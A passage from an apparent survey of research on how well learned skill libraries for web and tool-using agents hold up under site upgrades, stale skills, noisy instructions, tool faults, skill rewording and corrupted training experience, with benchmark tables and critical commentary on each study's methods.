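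If outdated skills were the main problem, learning new ones on the evolved site should help. Chen and colleagues tried this on Magento, using GPT-5 mini with Agent Skill Induction.

| Skill library | Evolved site, altered look | Evolved site, pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on the original site | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| Learned on the evolved site | 35.1% | 14.9% |

The new library did no better than the old one, with differences of about two tasks each. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no fixed library can prepare an agent for a pop-up, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that neither library mattered much. They didn't report this comparison on the clean evolved site, where a library matched to the new pages had the best chance of helping.

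### Choosing an action that the page allows

Chen and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost success without changing the library. Their method, Masked Prior-Guided Candidate Reranking, changes how the agent picks each action:

1. The model proposes two possible next actions, which can be ordinary clicks or calls to stored skills.
2. A program checks the current page to see whether the target of each action exists, is visible and enabled, and isn't covered by something else.
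3. A fixed formula scores each action for relevance, likely progress and readiness, and subtracts points for risk.
4. The model compares the two actions, with their scores and the results of the checks, and chooses one.

Failing a check lowers an action's score but does not rule it out, because the required button may be further down the page.

The idea behind the method comes from a mathematical model of an agent whose environment keeps changing. In that model, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

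preference × exp(estimated value ÷ α)

The preference comes from the skill library and the underlying agent, the estimated value comes from recent experience, and α sets how strongly the agent holds to its preference. Suppose the preference is 80 per cent for clicking a menu link and 20 per cent for closing a pop-up, but the estimated values are 0.1 for the link and 0.9 for closing the pop-up. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × exp(0.2) = 0.98 and 0.2 × exp(1.8) = 1.21, so the agent closes the pop-up 55 per cent of the time.

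Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much such an agent loses by having to learn about the changes, compared with an agent that uses the best policy for every task under the same pull towards the library. Over K tasks, the total shortfall grows no faster than roughly K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3), where V is the total amount of change in the environment. If V grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per task shrinks towards zero. The proof requires setting the length of the agent's memory in advance from a known V. It also doesn't cover the reranking method, which relies on checks of the current page instead of values estimated from earlier tasks.

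The next table compares the two ways of choosing actions, using GPT-5 mini and the same frozen Agent Skill Induction library.

| Condition | Ordinary choice | Reranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.8% | 56.7% | +3.9 |
| Original, altered look | 53.0% | 57.1% | +4.1 |
| Original, pop-up | 26.7% | 33.2% | +6.5 |
| Evolved | 42.8% | 43.3% | +0.5 |
| Evolved, altered look | 34.3% | 37.2% | +2.9 |
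| Evolved, pop-up | 17.8% | 20.0% | +2.2 |
| Average | 37.9% | 41.3% | +3.4 |

Reranking raised the agent's success rate on the original site but barely changed it on the new version, so the gap between the two grew from 10.0 to 13.4 points.

Most of the benefit also seems to come from having the model reconsider its choice. On Magento, the agent succeeded on 32.7 per cent of tasks when it took the model's first proposal, 37.0 per cent when the model compared two proposals without any page checks, and 39.2 per cent with the full method. The comparison alone gave two thirds of the gain. Chen and colleagues argue that extra computation can't explain the improvement, because success fell to 8.1 per cent when they replaced the comparison with a random choice. But the random choice also removed the extra model call, so that test shows only that picking actions at random is harmful.

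Reranking also raised Agent Workflow Memory's average on Magento from 28.1 to 36.1 per cent. That method has no callable skills, which again suggests that reranking helps the agent in general.

### Moving old skills to a new version of GitLab

El Hattami and colleagues designed skills that have something to fall back on when a page changes. They store each skill as a notebook, a file that mixes text with runnable code. Every step has a statement of its purpose and a written procedure. It can also have code, with one check to run before the step and another to run after it. On a new version, a step goes as follows:

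1. The program runs the first check. If the page has changed so that the check fails, the agent tries to repair the problem.
2. The program runs the step's code, if there is any, and then the second check.
3. If the second check fails, the agent follows the written procedure instead.
4. If that fails too, the agent gets only the purpose of the step and has to work out the rest.

If at least a quarter of the steps have failed or needed repair, the agent makes a new plan for the rest of the task. In the commit-history example, code that clicks "48 Commits" would fail on GitLab 16.11, but an agent could still follow an instruction to open the project's history.

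The checks use only what the browser shows, such as the address, the text on the page and the values in a form. One skill creates a merge request, a proposal to merge one version of some code into another. After the skill's first step, the check requires an address containing `/-/merge_requests/new`, the words "New merge request" and fields for the source and target branches. Such a check can also go out of date. If GitLab reworded the heading, the check would fail on the right page and the agent would fall back unnecessarily.

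A step gains code only after enough earlier runs support it, and it goes back to text if the code keeps needing repairs. These skills therefore normally change over time, but El Hattami and colleagues froze them for the migration test.

The test used 180 GitLab tasks from WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena. Agents built their skills or memories on GitLab 15.7. El Hattami and colleagues then used GitLab's official upgrade procedure to move the same data to versions 16.11 and 18.9. Before each task on a new version, they restored the skills or memories from 15.7, and after the task they discarded anything the agent had added. For comparison, other runs started on the new version with nothing stored. All the agents used GPT-5.3 Codex. ReasoningBank, one of the methods in the table below, stores written lessons about how to approach tasks.

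| Method | 16.11, fresh start | 16.11, old library | 18.9, fresh start | 18.9, old library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

With old libraries, Agent Workflow Memory did 14 points worse than with a fresh start, and ReasoningBank did about 11 points worse. SKILL.nb completed three fewer tasks out of 180 on version 16.11 and one more on 18.9. With a fresh start, every method did better on the newer versions than on 15.7, so the newer versions weren't harder in themselves. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that newer pages have more stable labels for a program to find. They found in the logs that the old memories often contained details such as identifiers for buttons that no longer existed.

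The agents that started fresh also learned during the 180 tasks, so the table compares an old library with learning on the new version, rather than with having no skills. The old workflows may have misled the agents, or they may have been harmless but less useful than new ones. Testing an agent without memory would settle this, but El Hattami and colleagues left theirs, CodeAct, out of the migration test. CodeAct had solved 31.2 per cent of the benchmark's original GitLab tasks, and Agent Workflow Memory 40.0 per cent. On the newer versions, Agent Workflow Memory scored 34 per cent with its old library, and CodeAct might have scored higher or lower than that.

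They also didn't test whether an old library does worse than a fresh start when the software stays the same, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea. Agents repeated all 812 tasks in the benchmark on unchanged software, with the memory from their first pass. Many requests were reworded and many tasks started from a different page. Success fell from 46.4 to 43.8 per cent for Agent Workflow Memory, from 49.8 to 49.4 for ReasoningBank and from 53.7 to 52.0 for SKILL.nb. The agents could still update their memories, so the conditions weren't identical. But these falls are much smaller than 11 or 14 points, so the change of version probably explains most of the losses.

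SKILL.nb's result also has two possible explanations. Its stored procedures may have worked on the new versions, or the agent may have fallen back so often that it was mostly solving the tasks itself. El Hattami and colleagues report the fallback rate only for a different test, of 258 hard tasks on unchanged software, where agents fell back in 18 per cent of them. The full system succeeded on 38.4 per cent of those tasks, compared with 31.0 per cent without fallbacks and 32.6 per cent without checks. The confidence intervals overlap, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a new version of a site. Either way, the migration result is encouraging for someone who only wants an old library to do no damage after an upgrade.

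### Finding stale skills before an agent uses them

Checking the skill file for out-of-date details takes less work than running hundreds of tasks after every update, but many outdated details don't affect whether the skill works. A pagination skill is stale if it has the agent send `per_page` and the service now requires `page_size`, but it still works if the service has only moved a documentation page that the skill links to for background.

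*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark built around this distinction. It has 880 cases, each pairing a skill with a possible change. In 281 of them, the change makes the skill stale. A language model generated 174 of these changes, and the other 107 are real and come from software registries and changelogs. They include moved web addresses, new version numbers, renamed settings and different login methods.

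The other 599 pairs are negative controls, in which the skill is still valid and a detector should not flag it. Nothing changes in 49 of them, and only the formatting of the skill file changes in 300. The remaining 250 are the hardest, because a real value changes, such as a version number in a comment, but the skill doesn't depend on it. People checked a random fifth of the benchmark and corrected details in 14 pairs, but none of the corrections changed whether a pair counted as stale.

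Fan and colleagues' detector, SkillGuard, first lists everything in a skill that refers to the outside world. A language model then marks each item as operational (the skill needs it to work) or incidental. SkillGuard checks only the operational items. The table compares it with other approaches. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of stale skills the method catches.

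| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms on valid skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the old text | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Check every address and version | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Scan for outdated packages | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Extract requirements in one model call | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Run the skill in a complete test environment | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 negative controls, which puts the true rate on similar cases below about 0.6 per cent. Its recall is less certain. It caught 32 of 42 stale skills (76 per cent) with the best of five models, but only 24 per cent with the weakest. In this test SkillGuard also received a description of each change, including the old value, so it only had to decide whether the skill depended on that value.

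Finding changes without such help was harder. Fan and colleagues ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills, 22 of which they had already found to be stale. It flagged 12 of those 22 and two others, which a later review found were stale too. But it missed the other 10 known stale skills, so more than a quarter of the 35 skills it passed were out of date. A warning from SkillGuard is therefore worth acting on, but a skill that passes still needs a test run.

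Some changes break a skill even though every address and parameter in its file is still correct. For example, if a service starts to cap its pages at 20 items, a pagination skill that stops at the first page with fewer items than expected will fail. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard can miss assumptions that show up only when the skill runs.

A warning can also help a model repair a skill. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, it fixed 2 of 20. With a plain description of the change it fixed 12 of 20, and with SkillGuard's record of the failed item it fixed 25 of 32. The difference between the last two results could easily be chance. SkillGuard had caught only 32 of the original 42 skills, so detection and repair together fixed 60 per cent. A skill counted as fixed if the new value appeared in the file and the old one was gone. Nobody ran the repaired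 skills, and all three repairs to login methods failed even this simple test.

DriftBench measures whether a method can detect a stale skill, but not how much harm the skill does. Some stale skills may add only one extra step, if the agent corrects an old parameter after an error. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to give agents the stale and repaired versions of each skill and compare how often they succeed.

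### Moving to a different website

Two versions of GitLab still have a lot in common, but a different website may serve the same purpose with entirely different pages. Agent Skill Induction's sorting function, for example, did not match Target's sidebar. Code that clicks particular buttons will rarely work on a different site, but a written procedure might, because many sites have a search box, filters and forms.

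El Hattami and colleagues tested their agents on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded web pages. It has separate test sets for new tasks, new websites and new domains, which are broad categories of website. The table gives the percentage of steps each agent got right and, in brackets, the percentage of whole tasks. CodeAct has no memory, so it serves as a rough no-skill control.

| Agent | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
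|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 40.3 (3.3) | 31.7 (1.7) | 31.9 (1.0) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 43.6 (4.0) | 31.6 (1.6) | 35.5 (1.5) |
| ReasoningBank | 44.9 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.1) | 36.6 (1.6) |
| SKILL.nb | 45.0 (4.7) | 38.1 (4.1) | 39.7 (1.9) |

On new websites, SKILL.nb got 6.4 percentage points more steps right than CodeAct, while Agent Workflow Memory gained nothing. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that whole workflows can carry over between websites with similar purposes, and that smaller actions such as searching and filling in forms carry over between domains. However, the agents completed very few whole tasks, and the difference between 1.7 and 4.1 per cent is only about four of the 177 tasks on new websites.

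The experiment also measured less transfer than the names of the test sets suggest. Every agent started with an empty memory and could add to it while working through the test tasks, so the gains reflect learning during the test as well as any transfer between sites. The agents also differ in more than their memories, so not all of SKILL.nb's advantage over CodeAct comes from its skills.

A stricter test would freeze a skill library learned on one shop, then compare how agents perform on a second shop with that library, with no library, and with a library learned on the second shop. The test could detect a difference in whole-task success only if agents completed far more than 4 per cent of the tasks.

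## Perturbing instructions and tool results during a task

An agent can also fail on an interface it knows well when a user words a request badly or a tool returns an error. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are controlled changes to what the agent reads that don't change the task's correct outcome. Unlike the shortcut tasks in *SkillEvolBench*, every perturbed task has an unperturbed version, so comparing results on the two shows how much the change lowers performance.

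### What makes a perturbation valid

A perturbation must not change the correct end state or make it impossible for the agent to reach. In the earlier example, a fault makes page 3 of an issue list look empty. If the fault is permanent and the missing issues appear nowhere else, no skill can count all 140 issues, so a wrong answer is no evidence against the skill. If page 3 loads normally on a second request, the test is fair, because a skill that retries an empty page before stopping will get the full count.

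Changes that look harmless can also alter the correct answer. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) add distracting material to documents and spreadsheets, and had to rule out many such changes. For example, adding a worksheet invalidates a task that involves counting the worksheets in a file. A record from 1 January 1981 is a fair distraction when the question is about 1 January 1982, but if the task is to find "the date of this document", a second date may also be correct. Programs check that the original content is intact, a model reviews each change, and three people re-check a random sample. The reviewing model never sees the agents' scores, so it can't favour the changes that lower them most.

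In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) use a model to check that each edit changes only one part of the input, keeps the goal, leaves at least one way to reach it and doesn't stop the task from running. One of their examples seems to fail this check because it changes the goal. The edit changes the branch named in a coding request from "main" to "release", so an agent that works on "release" has done what the user asked.

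### Judging a pair of tasks by the end state

An agent may complete a perturbed task through different steps than it takes on the original, so comparing the steps would be misleading. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts metamorphic testing from software engineering, in which the tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the outputs still have the expected relationship. Its "action metamorphic relations" usually require the agent's runs on both versions of a task to pass the same check on the final state of the system.

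Gupta's changes include synonyms, other date formats, a different word order and irrelevant details. The table shows one of the benchmark's travel tasks beside such a rewording.

| | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." | "Bob has a conference coming up. On 5 January 2026, book him on whichever flight from LON to PAR costs least." |
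| Flights on offer | BA-200 for 500, AA-500 for 300 | The same |
| Required end state | Bob has a confirmed reservation on AA-500 | The same |

"Book Bob a good flight" would not be a valid rewording, because BA-200 might then be an acceptable choice. The benchmark also checks only for Bob's reservation on AA-500, so an agent that booked both flights would pass. A better check would also confirm that nothing else had changed.

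The success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent with the stronger rewordings. The benchmark has only 20 tasks and the model is now old, so the test's design is more useful than the size of the drop.

### Random noise, realistic faults and worst-case search

Gupta also makes tools fail at random. At the medium setting, 17.5 per cent of calls go wrong, through a fixed mixture of timeouts, rate limits (refusals to accept more requests for a while), partial replies, changed formats and outdated data. More runs give a more precise average result for that mixture, but they don't make it apply to a service with different faults. Random tests also tend to miss rare weaknesses. If one rewording in a hundred breaks a skill, a test with 20 random rewordings has an 82 per cent chance of missing the problem.

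To predict how often a skill will fail in a particular service, a tester needs to know which kinds of fault occur there and how often. Many benchmarks use realistic kinds of fault, but at frequencies their designers chose. These benchmarks can show which faults an agent handles, but not how often it will fail in practice. Their rankings of which faults do the most damage may also be unreliable. Gupta names rate limits as the most damaging fault, but agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits alone and in 79 of 80 with timeouts alone. Gupta also lists faults that retrying can't fix, such as a suspended account, and these may make the correct end state unreachable.

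A worst-case search looks for the valid changes that reduce a skill's performance the most. A change that makes the skill fail repeatedly reveals a real weakness, even if it rarely occurs in ordinary use. Finding no such change does not rule out a weakness, since a better search might find one. The failure rate does not estimate everyday performance, because the search selects for failures. Deliberate attacks through skills are a separate subject, in which researchers usually measure how often the attack succeeds.

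### Noise from users and from tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to user instructions and tool results, using categories taken from logs of real conversations between users and agents. Instructions may be vague, contradictory or long-winded, for example, and tools may fail, return incomplete or false results, or add irrelevant output. A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised that model's prompt to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the final prompt for every agent.

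The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be under everyday noise. They also aren't a true worst case for each agent, because the search targeted a different agent. Some categories fit poorly with the rule that the goal must stay the same. For example, "topic drift" covers users who change their main request during the conversation.

The table averages the scores for 25 combinations of model and reasoning mode, each with four attempts per task.

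| Tasks | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench (food delivery, shops and travel) | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Search (questions that need several facts) | 36.4% | Not tested | 29.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 per cent relative to the clean scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to noise from tools than from users. They suggest that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means, but cannot get a fact elsewhere if a tool fails to return it. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered accuracy by 22 points and user noise by 7, but on VitaBench the two drops differed by less than 2 points.

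Failed calls were the most damaging tool fault, and contradictory instructions were the most damaging user fault. Vague instructions had little effect. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or end. A test of the pagination skill should therefore include a fault on a middle page as well as on the first.

Wang and colleagues also define a stricter score that requires every step to be valid as well as the outcome. An agent that acts on a false reply for a while, then detects the error and recovers, would fail. A good skill might teach an agent to recover from errors, so the end state is the better main measure for testing skills.

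### Where the information is altered, and how

Xu and colleagues alter information in four places: the user's request, written procedures such as policies, context from earlier conversation, and tool descriptions. In each place, the information can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. They don't alter what the tools return, so their results complement those of AgentNoiseBench.

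In one finance task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The correct method is to subtract the earnings multiple paid for the target from the buyer's multiple, then multiply the difference by the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The perturbation removes the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from notes about an earlier conversation, but the number still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent calculated 4.5 × 466 and answered 2,097, without searching the deck for the missing number or asking the user for it.

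Xu and colleagues ran ten models in Codex CLI on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks that use ordinary software applications. Each model attempted each version of each task once.

| Benchmark | Clean score | Perturbed score | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
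| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks under perturbation, but models with higher clean scores did not always lose less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and lost 46.6 per cent of it, while Kimi-K3 started at 40.0 and lost 2.5 per cent. Relative losses for single models on Toolathlon are imprecise, because a clean score of 25 means only about six solved tasks.

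Xu and colleagues conclude that where a perturbation occurs matters more than what kind it is. They base this on which tasks suffer, not on how large the losses are. For each pair of perturbations, they measured how closely the losses on individual tasks correlated. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs in the same place, 0.37 for pairs of the same kind and 0.39 for pairs with neither in common. The finding is tentative because the difference between the first two averages is only 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.15.

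The most damaging place to perturb also depended on the benchmark. On APEX-Agents, it was the written procedures. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination of place and kind of perturbation, so the kind mattered there too. A tester who can run only a few perturbations has some reason to spread them over all four places, but shouldn't expect the most damaging place on one benchmark to be the most damaging on another.

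A false tool description lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made smaller changes to tool lists and found the opposite order. A false description can do a lot of damage because the tool still runs and produces no error to alert the agent.

Agents rarely notice such problems by themselves. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

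### Testing the skill as well as the agent

None of these three benchmarks tests learned skills. To adapt them, a tester can run the clean and perturbed versions of each task with and without the frozen library, then compare the skill gain on the clean version with the gain on the perturbed one. Perturbation can increase the gain as well as reduce it. For example, a pagination skill with a rule for retrying failed requests might add nothing on a reliable service but help a lot on an unreliable one.

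The agents with and without the skill should face the same perturbations. A tester can write reworded requests in advance, but random tool faults are harder to match. With a fault rate of 17.5 per cent per call, an agent that makes three calls has a 44 per cent chance of meeting at least one fault, and an agent that makes six has a 68 per cent chance. An agent whose skill adds careful checks would therefore face more faults than an agent without the skill. The tester can avoid this by attaching the fault to a particular request, such as the first request for page 3. The skill file should also stay unchanged, since rewriting it, as *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) does, tests something else.

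Yu and colleagues published a small comparison of this kind. They used the ACE method to learn a playbook of written rules from clean spreadsheet tasks, then froze it. An agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 80 new tasks with and without the playbook. One noisy version of the tasks added distracting sentences to the request, and the other added distracting material to the files, usually an extra worksheet. The table gives the average success over three runs, each with a newly learned playbook.

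| Test tasks | Without skills | With skills | Skill gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.58% | 90.00% | +10.42 |
| Distracting sentences in the request | 83.75% | 77.50% | −6.25 |
| Distracting material in the files | 82.50% | 78.75% | −3.75 |

The playbook raised scores by 10 points on clean tasks but lowered them on noisy ones. The agent without skills scored 3 or 4 points higher with noise, so the noise hadn't made the tasks harder in general. That rise and the exact size of the playbook's harm may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 10-point gain disappearing in both noisy versions.

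Some failures came from rules that were too cautious. The playbook told the agent to list every worksheet and check the file's structure before writing anything. On one task, the agent finished in 13 steps without distracting sentences, but with them it used all 40 of its steps and never submitted an answer. The agent without skills solved the same noisy task. But only 6 of the 21 newly failed tasks ended at a step or output limit. On another task, the agent with the playbook finished early with a wrong answer.

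The result depends on how the agent learned its skills. Yu and colleagues tested two other methods on the spreadsheets with distracting material, where the agent scored 82.50 per cent without skills. It scored 87.50 per cent with skills learned through SkillOpt, but only 81.67 per cent with skills learned through RethinkSkill, although those skills had raised its score by 8.75 points on clean tasks.

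*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), the source of RethinkSkill, reports a similar earlier test. It compared each learned skill with the skill it started from, rather than with no skill, on tasks with altered wording, added distractions or a different output format or interface. With GPT-5.5 on spreadsheets, almost all of the improvement survived: the learned skill was 35.6 points better on the ordinary test and 35.5 points better on the altered tasks. On a set of search questions, an improvement of 2.3 points shrank to 0.2. The spreadsheet result contrasts sharply with that of Yu and colleagues, but the models and perturbations differ. Liu and colleagues also average over all their changes, including new output formats, which alter what counts as a correct answer.

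For behaviour stored in a model's weights, the equivalent test compares the model before and after training. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on AgentNoiseBench's noisy retail tasks from 24.1 to 31.8 per cent. Training that also corrupted some of the user instructions and tool results raised it to 36.4 per cent and improved results on clean benchmarks. The training covered tool use in general, so these results may not show how well a skill for one recurring procedure would survive noise.

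## Perturbing the skill and the experience behind it

Testing a skill on noisy tasks misses two weaknesses. The agent may rely on the skill's exact wording, so an edit that should be harmless can make the skill less useful. Researchers test for this by rewriting the skill. The skill may also contain a fault learned from bad records, which can do harm even on clean tasks. To test for such faults, researchers corrupt the experience the agent learns from.

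### Rewriting a skill

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* tests skill rewrites on agents whose model and skills developed together. In this training, called co-evolution, the model attempts tasks with its current skill library, and training adjusts its weights so that it succeeds more often. The training program also proposes new or revised skills and tends to keep those that help the current model. Developers then report the final model's success with the final library. In practice, people may keep editing the skills without retraining the model.

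The researchers kept each finished model fixed and had GPT-4o rewrite its skills in three ways. The table shows an example of each, using the pagination skill "Request pages until one comes back empty".

| Rewrite | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Different words, same procedure | "Keep fetching pages until you get one with no items" |
| Incomplete | A necessary step disappears, or irrelevant advice joins the skill | "Request pages" |
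| Misleading | A wrong strategy replaces the right one | "Request the first page and assume the list ends there" |

In one of the study's incomplete rewrites, an instruction to heat an item before placing it anywhere became "Place the item anywhere." For each task, the agent received the same selection of skills in every version, so retrieval could not explain a difference in results.

An agent that follows a skill's meaning should do equally well with the reworded version. But an agent that ignores its skills would pass too, so the test also needs rewrites that change the prescribed action. An agent that reads its skills should behave differently with these rewrites, though it may still complete the task. It might request only the first page, then notice a link to the next one and follow it. A high score with a misleading skill can therefore mean the agent rejected bad advice or never used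 the skill.

One way to tell these apart would be to change an instruction that affects the trajectory but not the answer. For example, the skill could specify 50 items per page instead of 25. Both settings give the right count, and the log shows which one the agent used. The study includes no rewrites of this kind.

### Measuring consistency

The study compares results task by task:

Consistency rate = share of tasks with the same outcome (success or failure) under the original and reworded skills

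Comparing success rates can miss many changes in individual outcomes. Suppose 9 of 100 tasks go from success to failure after a rewording, and 8 go from failure to success. The success rate falls by only 1 point, but the consistency rate, the share of tasks whose outcome stays the same, is 83 per cent. Outcomes also vary between identical runs, so the researchers ran the original skills twice and used the agreement between those runs as a noise floor.

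For incomplete and misleading skills, the reported resistance rate is the share of all tasks that the agent solves both without skills and with the altered ones. This rate can't exceed the success rate without skills, so it isn't comparable between benchmarks. To pass the test, an agent must also succeed at least as often with the altered skills as with none.

The table covers four training methods on five sets of tasks. All figures are percentages.

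| Method and tasks | No skills | Original | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | Consistency (noise floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 74.5 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 87.0 (92.9) |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 45.9 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 83.2 (91.9) |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 34.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 86.1 (93.6) |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 63.3 | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 84.2 (92.2) |
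| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 15.8 | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 77.5 (94.4) |
| ARISE, competition mathematics | 75.3 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 82.1 (93.7) |

Rewording lowered success in every row. It removed 14 per cent of the skill gain on WebShop and 93 per cent for ReSkill on ALFWorld, where the gain fell from 13.6 points to 1.0. Between 13 and 23 per cent of outcomes changed, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between identical runs, so every agent failed the consistency test. Even with the worst rewrite, each agent performed slightly better than with no skills.

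On ScienceWorld, rewording the skills lowered performance by 10.9 points, while misleading advice lowered it by only 2.6. This gap is weak evidence that wording matters more than strategy, because the rewrites differed in more than their meaning. In SkillRL's library, for example, rewording changed each skill's main rule, its condition for use and its notes on past mistakes, while the misleading version changed only the main rule. The researchers also didn't check that every misleading strategy was wrong.

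### Did the rewording preserve the meaning?

Any accidental change GPT-4o made to the procedures could justify a change in the agents' behavior, so the researchers audited all 190 reworded passages from the SkillRL and ReSkill libraries. Two models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o, compared each original with its rewording without being told which was which. The researchers also hid 20 identical pairs and 40 pairs with an incomplete or misleading second version among the passages.

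Both models judged all 190 rewordings equivalent to the originals. They also accepted every identical pair and rejected all 40 altered ones, so they weren't approving everything. A person checked 95 of the rewordings and found no changes in meaning.

This is good evidence, although the model that wrote the rewordings was also one of the judges, and the audit left out Evolving-RL and ARISE. Only 15 of the 190 passages came from ReSkill. Its libraries hold seven or eight skills, so one badly worded passage could affect many tasks.

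A rewording can also keep its meaning for a reader but remove something the agent needs. One reworded passage used "grab" instead of "take", which is the ALFWorld command for picking up an object. Part of the loss may therefore come from the agent's reliance on exact action names, which Gu and colleagues measured in other fine-tuned models.

### Why training can make wording matter

The researchers also tested earlier versions of each model with the final library and its rewrites. In five of the six rows above, at least one kind of rewrite did significantly more damage as training went on. Before training, SkillRL's model solved 5.2 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with the final library, 12.1 per cent with the misleading version and 21.7 per cent with no skills. By the end of training, the order had reversed, and the model solved 88.8 per cent with the final library, 77.1 per cent with the misleading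 version and 73.3 per cent with no skills.

A small mathematical model in the paper shows how this can happen. An agent chooses between two answers using two clues, the skill's meaning and its wording. The meaning has a fixed strength, a. The wording has strength b, which grows as training selects skills whose phrasing suits the model. If the agent weighs both clues in the best way, its chance of being right is

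Original wording: Φ(√(a + b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a rewording, the second clue carries no information, but the agent still gives it the same weight:

New wording: Φ(a ÷ √(a + b))

With a = 1, the chances are as follows.

| Strength of the wording clue, b | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |

The agent improves with the original wording and gets worse with any other. This shows that selecting skills for one model can cause this problem, but not that it caused the losses in the experiments.

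Co-evolution may also make a model worse at working alone. A SkillRL model solved 57.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks after its library was removed, while a model trained without skills averaged 70.6 per cent over its last five saved versions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of tasks and different versions of the simulator. If it holds, part of the measured gain from skills is ability the model would have had if trained without them.

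All these agents use models with 4 or 7 billion parameters, and each result comes from one training run. A larger model may depend less on the wording of a skill file it never trained with, but the study doesn't test this.

### Corrupting the experience

Yu and colleagues studied the other weakness with RSE-Bench, the benchmark used for the noisy spreadsheet tests in the previous section. It can add four kinds of noise while the agent is learning.

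| Noise | Change | Example for the pagination skill |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Irrelevant or misleading remarks join the request | The user suggests reusing last month's report template, which doesn't apply |
| Evidence | Distracting material joins the files or pages the agent searches | An old list of issues sits beside the current one |
| Record | About a quarter of the agent's text and the tool replies disappears from the trajectory | The reply showing an empty last page is missing |
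| Binding | The record carries the result of a different attempt | A correct count of 140 arrives marked as a failure |

Instruction and evidence noise affect the attempt itself. Record and binding noise damage only what the learning method reads afterwards, so the agent works normally and receives the correct score. Record noise deletes blocks of 32 characters without marking the gaps.

The benchmark varies the learning and test conditions independently, which separates harm during learning from harm during use. If an agent learns from noisy experience and then takes a clean test, any loss compared with clean learning comes from its skills. If only the test is noisy, the loss comes from conditions during use.

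The agent goes through 50 learning tasks three times, and 30 other tasks are used to choose which version of its skills to keep. The frozen skills are then tested on 50 or 80 tasks. Yu and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for each combination of learning method, model and noise. They used six benchmarks, covering spreadsheets, documents, household tasks and sequences of related work.

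### Which noise hurt which method

The table gives the skill gain on clean tests in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. Each column is a different learning condition.

| Method | Model | Clean | Instruction | Evidence | Record | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +3.3 | +1.4 | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.2 | +2.6 | +1.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
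| RethinkSkill | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +4.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +3.1 |
| RethinkSkill | GPT-5.2 | +5.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| SkillOpt | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +6.5 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +4.5 | +5.0 |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.2 | +6.1 | +2.4 | +3.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
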